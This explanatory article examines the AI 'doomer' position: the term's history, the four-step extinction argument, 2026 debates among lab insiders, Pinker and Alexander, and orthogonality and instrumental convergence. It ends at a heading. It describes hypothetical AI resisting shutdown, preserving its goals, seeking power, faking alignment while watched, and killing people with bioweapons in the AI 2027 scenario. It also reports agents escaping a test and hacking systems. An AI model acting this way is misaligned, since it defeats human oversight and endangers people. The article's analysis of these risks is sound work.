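# The "doomer" position on AI: how machines might kill or subjugate humanity, and how that claim is argued

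## What is the "doomer" position, and who is called a doomer?

In debates about artificial intelligence, a "doomer" is someone who thinks that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The central worry is loss of control, in which companies build machines more capable than any person, fail to give them the right goals, and then cannot switch them off. Critics use the word far more often than the people it describes do, mostly as a put-down. The label covers people with very different views, including some who run AI companies and others who want governments to ban what those companies are trying to build.

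Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans, and humanity as a whole, at nearly every mental task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can automate most of the tasks people now perform. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and an AI that pursues other goals is misaligned. A rogue AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it.

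Journalists use "rogue" more loosely. In September 2026, Rozen wrote for Reuters that some of OpenAI's AI agents "went rogue" that summer, when one broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could still pause its tests afterwards, whereas doomers fear a system that would leave no such option.

### The word and its three meanings

The word "doomer" is much older than the AI debate. Wiktionary quotes a use from 1590 in which the heavens are "doomers of men's deedes", meaning judges. The modern sense developed on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then decline. By February 2005, members of one message board were sorting one another into optimists, moderates and doomers. Doomers expected an economic depression as oil ran short, and then mass starvation. By 2020, newspapers were using the word for young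 people who had given up hope on climate change, and internet jokes that played on "boomer" helped it spread. Social media users then began applying it to people who were pessimistic about AI.

Many oil and climate doomers thought it was too late to act. That part of the word's history misleads when the subject is AI, where "doomer" can mean a person who believes any of three things:

- extinction is plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it;
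- extinction is very likely;
- extinction is certain, so there is no point in trying to prevent it.

A large part of the AI field believes that human extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, have said so publicly, as have the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Far fewer think extinction is very likely. The best known of these are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They expect attempts to prevent extinction to fail but still think the attempts are worth making.

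Hardly anyone in the AI debate thinks extinction is certain. Even Soares, who said in 2025 that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place, was campaigning for governments to halt AI development, which suggests he thought extinction could still be prevented.

People who fit one of these descriptions often object to the word "doomer". Outsiders chose it, and many of them mean it as ridicule. It makes an opinion based on evidence, which better evidence could change, sound like tribal membership. It also suggests a general gloom about technology, when many of these people are enthusiastic about nearly every technology except AI. And it conflates how likely a catastrophe is with what to do about it. Two people can both put the risk at one in ten while one wants a ban and the other wants to build quickly and carefully.

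Rob Bensinger of MIRI once proposed replacement labels based only on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, but none caught on. They were "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from about 20% to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (Fortune, 2025). He objected to being described as someone who "wants to slow things down", because his father's death had made him want the benefits of AI sooner. Thirteen months later he published an essay calling for slower development, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By then the description was partly accurate, though he was still building the technology.

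### Three outcomes that share the name "doom"

People use "doom" to mean different things. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the ability to restore a viable civilization. Permanent human disempowerment means that people have lost any meaningful influence over the long-term future and have no realistic way to regain it, though they might still be numerous, healthy and even rich.

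Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and people live all over the planet, some with little dependence on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what happens to the last survivors. Those who predict disempowerment must instead show that the loss is permanent, because people often delegate decisions to machines and institutions and later take them back.

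Sienicki and Sienicki put part of this into symbols. Let *C* be an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilization, let *E* be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three once *C* has happened. Then:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

The final term covers a slow route, in which people hand over one decision after another without any disaster. Evidence that humanity can recover from disasters raises *Q* and shrinks the product, but it doesn't change the final term. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for the formula, but it explains how two people can argue about "doom" while one is thinking of a plague and the other of a gradual loss of influence over decisions.

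News coverage often uses the word more broadly. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, "doom" also includes people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Many of the same researchers worry about these dangers too, but the narrower doomer position concerns an AI that acts in ways nobody asked for, rather than one that follows a user's harmful instructions.

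### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its parables and technical detail, the case runs as follows.

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
2. It will act as an agent, in the sense that it will pursue long-term goals.
3. Nobody will manage to align it, so its goals will differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. An unaligned agent of that power will kill everyone or do something as bad.

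Doomers support the first step by pointing to the speed of recent progress and to the companies that now state superintelligence as their aim. Their argument for the second step is mostly commercial. A system that can make a plan and carry it out over weeks is worth more than one that only answers questions, and companies already sell AI that plans and acts. The argument requires only that the machine behave as though it had goals, not that it really have them, which philosophers may doubt is possible.

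The third step is the claim that no one currently has a method known to work on a system much cleverer than the people supervising it. The fourth draws on the idea that very few goals would leave room for humans if a powerful enough agent pursued them without limit, because humans use resources and might interfere. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a system need be neither conscious nor hostile to do catastrophic harm, though they add that a capable AI need not seek power.

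Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without becoming powerful enough to overturn civilization, so they reject the first step or think it far off. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon. They disagree with the doomers at the third step, because they assume that its operators will keep control of it, and they fear or hope that the first country to build it will overpower all the rest. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, objects to the fourth step. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

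Because the conclusion needs all four steps, its probability is the product of theirs, with each step estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance arrives at about 6%, while someone who gives every step 90% arrives at about 66%. A worried professor and a MIRI researcher can therefore accept the same argument and both be called doomers, but reach very different estimates because they differ only in how likely they think each step is.

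People who hold this view describe three main ways the last step could happen. A rogue AI might attack people directly, for instance with an engineered disease, to stop them from interfering with it. An AI might ignore people and use up the land, energy or materials they need to live. Or machines might take charge and keep people alive as pets or subjects, which would be permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

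### From specialist worry to front-page news

For years, this discussion took place mostly among researchers and on a few internet forums. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested the one-sentence format, and the organizers said they wanted to make it easier to speak up about extreme risks. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 AI professors, Hinton and Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

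The sentence gives no probability of extinction, doesn't explain how it might happen and proposes no policy. That is surely part of why so many people could sign it. It also means the signatures show only that the belief that extinction is plausible enough to act on had become respectable among experts, not that the experts thought extinction likely. Critics at the time, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that some of the signatories were investing heavily in the technology they warned about.

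Yudkowsky and Soares took the much stronger claim to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. It includes an invented story of how that might happen and proposes an international halt as the remedy.

A thread on X a year later reached far more people than either the statement or the book. In it, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his charge that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe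 it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company.

Coxon argued, more narrowly than the headlines suggested, that the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure of the race. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the work fake. Coxon said researchers see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

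Jacob Coxon's resignation became newsworthy when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving, replied to it. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) includes these statements. A few days later, Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

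These people were not all predicting the same thing. Coxon's prediction ran to the end of the decade, little more than three years away, while Hubinger's covered ten years; paddo's post wrongly gives Hubinger's figure as one for "this decade". Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that week, expected people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment, after which, he wrote, "most people could die". That leaves open whether humanity would go extinct. The episode is strong evidence of what insiders believe, but it added no new argument or data about whether they are right.

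The size of a warning's audience doesn't show whether the warning is true. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public had changed more than the message had. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, American opinion had turned sharply against data centers and the electricity they use. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and which can amplify true warnings as easily as false ones.

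Politicians reacted within two days. Rozen reported that Democrats led the calls for new rules and that fewer Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, was already pushing a bipartisan bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Others wanted a special session of Congress or a select committee. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency. The senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The most drastic proposal, which lawmakers presented on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to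 police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

President Trump had taken the opposite view on 14 September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recalled that David Sacks, who advises him on AI, had already portrayed the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. "Doomer", which peak-oil hobbyists had once used to tease one another, was now a term of abuse in national politics, and its targets included the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies.

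## How do critics describe the view, and do its holders accept the description?

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, described the AI companies as having a "fixation on a coming machine god". He argued that this fixation worsens a more mundane danger, the kind seen when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski described the feared machine as having its own "hypergoals", which it would pursue by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, probably the best-known academic critic, is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complained that these discussions are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI", and that they pile one dubious assumption on another in "a chain of abstract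 reasoning".

Some of the critics' description is fair, since the doomer argument is a chain of steps. The claim that the view is "unmoored from real AI" was easier to believe in 2023 than after Evan Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic publicly said they shared the fear. The phrase "machine god" is a caricature, though a few doomers have written things that invite it.

Williams (2026) gives a more careful summary in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributing three beliefs to many people who work on AI safety. They believe that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress; that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task; and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams observes that each belief combines a view about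 where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. None of them includes a claim that anyone will die. A person could accept all three and expect a golden age, so the fear can't be refuted by disputing only the timetable or justified by defending only the direction.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The fullest recent argument over what doomers believe began on 20 September 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, told Pinker on X that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport", said he attacked ideas and not people, and stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximizer, an imagined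 AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), addressing four arguments from Pinker's letter and accusing him of writing dishonorably on the subject. Pinker responded on 23 November with a very long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

The tone of the dispute hides a fair amount of agreement. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) points out that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, and that neither wants a ban (though Alexander would apparently accept one on smarter-than-human minds if alignment research fails). On this reading, they disagree about the nature of the machine. Robbins asks Alexander, who fears something "significantly smarter than humans", what it would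 be smarter at.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker's first argument is that doomers treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that they can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI, and then to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism whose makeup suits it to some problems and not to others, and what it can know about the world depends on observation and experiment. The argument makes separate claims about breadth of ability and about knowledge, so a reply to one may not answer the other.

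Pinker had made the claim about breadth before, in a 2022 email debate about whether larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker suggested defining intelligence "in terms of mechanism rather than magic", roughly as a capacity for using information to reach goals in a particular environment. New Savanna's *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) quotes his rejection of intelligence as "an undefined superpower" and infers from his definition that intelligence is a relation between a device and its surroundings. A device could then be brilliant in one setting and useless in another.

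Oddly enough, his definition closely resembles one from the other side. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ runs over every environment a computer could simulate (with some technical conditions). V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

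"A single quantity" accurately describes this strand of theory, but having a single score doesn't imply omniscience. Even the agent with the highest possible score starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn this by acting and observing the results. Two agents with the same score could also be good at very different things. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, because no program can compute K(μ) in general.

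Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to speaking about intelligence in amounts. He notes that Legg and Hutter collected some 70 definitions from experts, and that the psychologist Edwin Boring admitted in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test". Brock concludes that people who talk this way have never justified treating intelligence as a quantity, however they define it.

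Alexander tries to make the argument without defining intelligence. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that this will happen just short of human ability. This claim is much weaker than the one Pinker attributes to doomers, and it doesn't involve omniscience.

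Alexander does defend the idea of general ability, partly with a finding that Pinker accepts. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize the pattern as a general factor, *g*. Alexander cites research that found a similar pattern in rats, work by Reader, Hager and Laland on primates, and a study by MacLean and colleagues that he says found something similar in birds. AI models appear to show it too. He writes that from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that translate best have also written the best sonnets and forecast political events most accurately, often without being trained specifically for those tasks.

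In 2022, in comments that Aaronson published, Pinker wrote that general intelligence counts as one-dimensional only because statisticians can always find "a single statistical principal component" in measurements that correlate with one another. If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.3, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10, or 37%, of the variation in scores. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the share rises to 91%. Finding a general factor is therefore not very informative without knowing its size. Even a large one describes how the minds in the sample differ from each other, and it provides no unit for measuring a new kind of mind. AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. Pinker asked, "What is the IQ of GPT-3, or DALL-E, or AlphaGo?" and answered that the question "makes no sense."

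In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania guesses that the single scale of intelligence seems so natural because people who spent years defending *g* against bad objections may have come to think it applies to all species and to machines.

The animal studies are the weaker part of Alexander's case. A general factor among rats describes how individual rats differ, and doesn't show that chimpanzees have more of the same thing. MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species, but on only two tasks, both testing self-control. The pattern across AI models is better evidence because it concerns the systems in dispute. However, each new model gets more data, computing power and engineering than the one before, so its scores might all rise together even if the underlying abilities were separate. That possibility does little to support Pinker's view, because if more resources improve nearly every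 ability at once, one should expect machines that outperform people at nearly everything, whether or not intelligence is "one thing".

Calling a system a mechanism also doesn't show where its limits are. Pinker conceded something close to this in conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch objected that thinking, unlike an algorithm for a fixed problem, need not stop or produce the answer anyone intended. "I am a computer program," he said, and Pinker agreed that by "algorithm" he had meant "a mechanism or a computer program". Human brains are also mechanisms, and they are not limited to the problems people faced on the savanna.

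### Pinker's forecasts

If the limits of a mechanism are a matter for evidence, Pinker's guesses about them can be checked. Alexander argues that Pinker has guessed badly since 2019. With each generation of AI, Alexander writes, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was.

The clearest test came from the 2022 debate. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at trivial puzzles, such as counting the trophies on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved the trophy puzzle easily, and by October 2026 Alexander could add that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

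In February 2023, Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Under that remark, Alexander placed a chart of results from METR, an organization that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. Growth on that measure has been roughly exponential. This second forecast is harder to score than the first, because doubting exponential improvement doesn't mean predicting a halt, and growth that looks exponential on one scale can look like a straight line on another.

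Pinker took some of the blunders of early models as signs of what such a mechanism could not do, and the next models stopped making them. That is a good reason to distrust his sense of which failures reveal a lasting limit. This doesn't refute his general thesis, because he never specified where the limits were, but for the same reason nobody can use it to predict whether the next generation of models will be dangerous.

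### Does the need for experiment limit a superintelligence?

Alexander's replies mostly concern breadth. Pinker's point about knowledge needs a different answer, because a model could get better at every existing task and still lack a fact that nobody has collected.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work required an extraordinary amount of reasoning but no laboratory. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone how a new virus would spread through a city, because the answer depends on details of human bodies and habits that may not be in any database. Even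 spectacular broad improvement therefore does not answer Pinker's objection.

AI's need for experiments may not offer much protection. Human scientists need them too, so this is no reason to think that AI will stop at their level. A better reasoner can learn more from each result, choose the next experiment more wisely, and start from everything that people have already published. Some experiments are also quick and cheap. An AI can test within seconds whether a piece of code breaks into a computer, or which of two messages is more persuasive.

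Holders of the view differ over this more than Pinker acknowledges. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists the speed of the outside world and the need for data among the limits on even a very powerful AI, though he still expected such an AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further the other way in *That Alien Message* (2008). He wrote that an ideal superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. That is about as close as a prominent doomer has come to the omniscience Pinker complains of, and critics can reasonably hold it against him. Even so, Yudkowsky's machine still needs observations, and they give it a hypothesis to consider rather than certain knowledge.

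Pinker's objection is strongest against stories in which an AI escapes from a data center and succeeds on its first attempt at a complicated attack on the physical world. It is much weaker against *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project in 2025 and that Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay. In the scenario's darker ending, the AI first gives people "cures for most diseases" and fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. An AI in that position has had years to experiment, with people's permission and help. Pinker's objection implies that such a takeover would be slower. The extra time could help, since people might notice that something is wrong, but in this story they are grateful for the cures and do not look.

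### Do doomers imagine power-hungry machines, certain doom and a war?

In 2022 Pinker mocked the idea "that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Holders of the view reject this description more firmly than any of his others. In comments under a forum copy of the debate, *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* (2022), readers complained that he had missed instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for very different goals. On this account, a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power would help it achieve its goal.

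One reader wondered whether Pinker had not come across the idea. Another recalled the computer scientist Stuart Russell explaining it to Pinker on a podcast, which makes ignorance an unlikely excuse. A third asked whether the concept was central to AI research in general or only to the forum's own version of it. The description was still in use in late November, when the episode notes for Pinker's appearance on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), included the question, "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Most doomers would say that it doesn't, and that their argument doesn't depend on it. They still need to explain to critics why an AI would pursue any goal hard enough for power to matter.

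The charge of certainty fits only a few people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to claiming the certainty its title suggests, but only on the condition that someone builds the AI. Alexander does not claim certainty. Pinker himself reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A reader of Hanania who was defending people worried about AI made the same distinction between Yudkowsky and a few others, who claim "virtual certainty", and Aaronson, who puts the risk at something like 5 to 10%.

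The case for worrying also doesn't depend on a high probability of disaster. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, an early response to Pinker, Freitas-Groff (2018) accepted Pinker's evidence that life has been getting better, but argued that tail risks (unlikely but enormous disasters) could be rising at the same time.

Pinker's essay is misleading about dates. The *AI 2027* team gave 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and the passage that Pinker himself quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. But just after giving Alexander's odds of extinction, Pinker writes that the team's "modal (most likely) year" was 2027, "about six weeks from now", and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A reader could easily conclude that they expected the end of the world within weeks.

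That passage also shows why "a war between humans and machines" is a poor description. The image comes more from films such as *The Terminator* than from anything doomers write, and Pinker doesn't use it here. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. The scenario is violent, but it has no opposing armies and no contest that people might win. The AI acts because it finds people "too much of an impediment", which makes it more like a developer clearing a site than a conqueror. Whether any machine could do this is a separate dispute, but critics who picture a war are arguing against a different scenario, in which humans know they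 are fighting.

### Andreessen's charge of contradiction

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of the doomers, objects that the AI they describe is both all-powerful and stupid, since it can outwit every government on Earth but can't see that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips. Pinker made much the same objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), finding it odd that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

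The objection works against one kind of story, in which the machine destroys the world because it takes an instruction too literally. Today's chatbots are already quite good at working out what people mean. For example, people who ask a chatbot for help with a mouse problem don't have to specify that the solution should leave the house intact.

The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's family does and use that understanding to steal. People know that natural selection favored sex because it produces children, and they use contraception anyway. In the same way, a superintelligence could predict in detail how horrified its makers would be and give their horror no weight, because greater intelligence would make its prediction more accurate without giving it a reason to care.

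This reply removes the contradiction but does not show that such a machine is likely. Critics can answer that companies train their models to act on people's wishes as well as recognize them, and that this training visibly works much of the time. The two sides then disagree about whether training gives a model the goals its makers intended or only behavior that looks right while they are watching.

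## Why would an AI turn against human control?

Doomers think an AI could turn against human control for much the same reason that a chess program defends its queen. The program protects the queen because keeping it makes a win more likely. An AI agent that plans ahead could likewise find that it would get more of its task done if nobody switched it off, and it could resist shutdown without anger, fear or any inner life.

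*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning step by step. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, so the goal they give an AI differs from the one they had in mind, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever the goal is, some things help to achieve it, such as staying switched on and keeping the goal unchanged. Eventually people notice that the AI is doing something they didn't intend, and they try to correct it or shut it down. This would interfere with its goal, so the AI resists, and it succeeds if it has meanwhile improved itself until it is far more capable than they are.

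That final step concerns a machine's ability to act against people, while its motive depends on the earlier steps. Philosophers have argued about each of those earlier steps: whether a very intelligent machine could have a goal people would find worthless or horrible, whether most goals would give it a reason to resist control, and whether training would leave it with such a goal.

### Could a very intelligent machine have a foolish goal?

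The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper and developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The name comes from the idea of two axes at right angles on a graph, where moving along one does not change the position on the other. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow gives the examples of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron, however intelligent it is.

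*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the idea that intelligence doesn't determine goals to David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that reason is the slave of the passions. People can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason alone can't make them want anything. By this argument, a machine whose goal was to compute digits of π would not decide to take up art or look after people just because it had become clever enough.

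Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". A philosopher could defend her view by arguing that some moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. A system that reasoned well enough would then become good. But the second premise is doubtful even for people, because some understand that cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway.

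A better objection, which Gallow raises about Bostrom's argument, accepts the thesis but denies that much follows from it. Even if intelligence is compatible with a huge range of desires, an AI trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. Its counterexamples to the strong version depend on the AI's surroundings. Doomers need a claim between the two, that high intelligence and a dangerous goal can coexist in the world as it is, and critics have given little reason to think they can't. The thesis therefore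 rebuts the argument that a superintelligence will be kind because it is intelligent, but it doesn't establish how likely an unkind one is.

### Why would different goals lead to the same behavior?

Doomers think they can predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its goal, because the same means serve very different goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed or switched off, so it has a reason to prevent both, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

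In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expected advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. According to the EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*, Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that virtually any AI would have by default unless its designers counteracted it. Bostrom later listed five means he expected most agents to pursue: preserving themselves, keeping their goals intact, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, which covers most of the others.

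Bostrom's definition moves quickly from one claim to another. He wrote that reaching these instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three separate claims in arguments of this kind:

- power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals;
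- a wide range of agents would actually pursue power;
- a wide range of agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control for good.

Only the third leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support little more than the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

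Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly convincing, because a high chance of failure is a drawback for almost any goal, and greater ability reduces that chance. But Gallow is right that ability can't remove every drawback, since a machine that cared about people would count harm to them as a drawback however easily it could inflict it.

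*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these scenarios imagine an agent whose other goals all follow from one overriding goal. It argues that real intelligence needs many values to adapt to an unpredictable world. A machine with many values would be less likely to sacrifice everything for one of them. However, power could help it pursue all of them, and having several values protects people only if at least one of them concerns people.

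Whether an AI would try to preserve its goal is disputed, and the question matters because an AI that resists changes to its goal will resist correction. In a simple example from Gallow, an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. The agent loses nothing by changing if it now prefers *a*, but it loses something if it now prefers *b*. So if we don't know what an agent desires, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.

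*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be correct about what counts as irrational, but it shouldn't reassure engineers much, because an agent that uses its present goal to decide whether to accept a new one still has a reason to refuse.

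### A theorem about power

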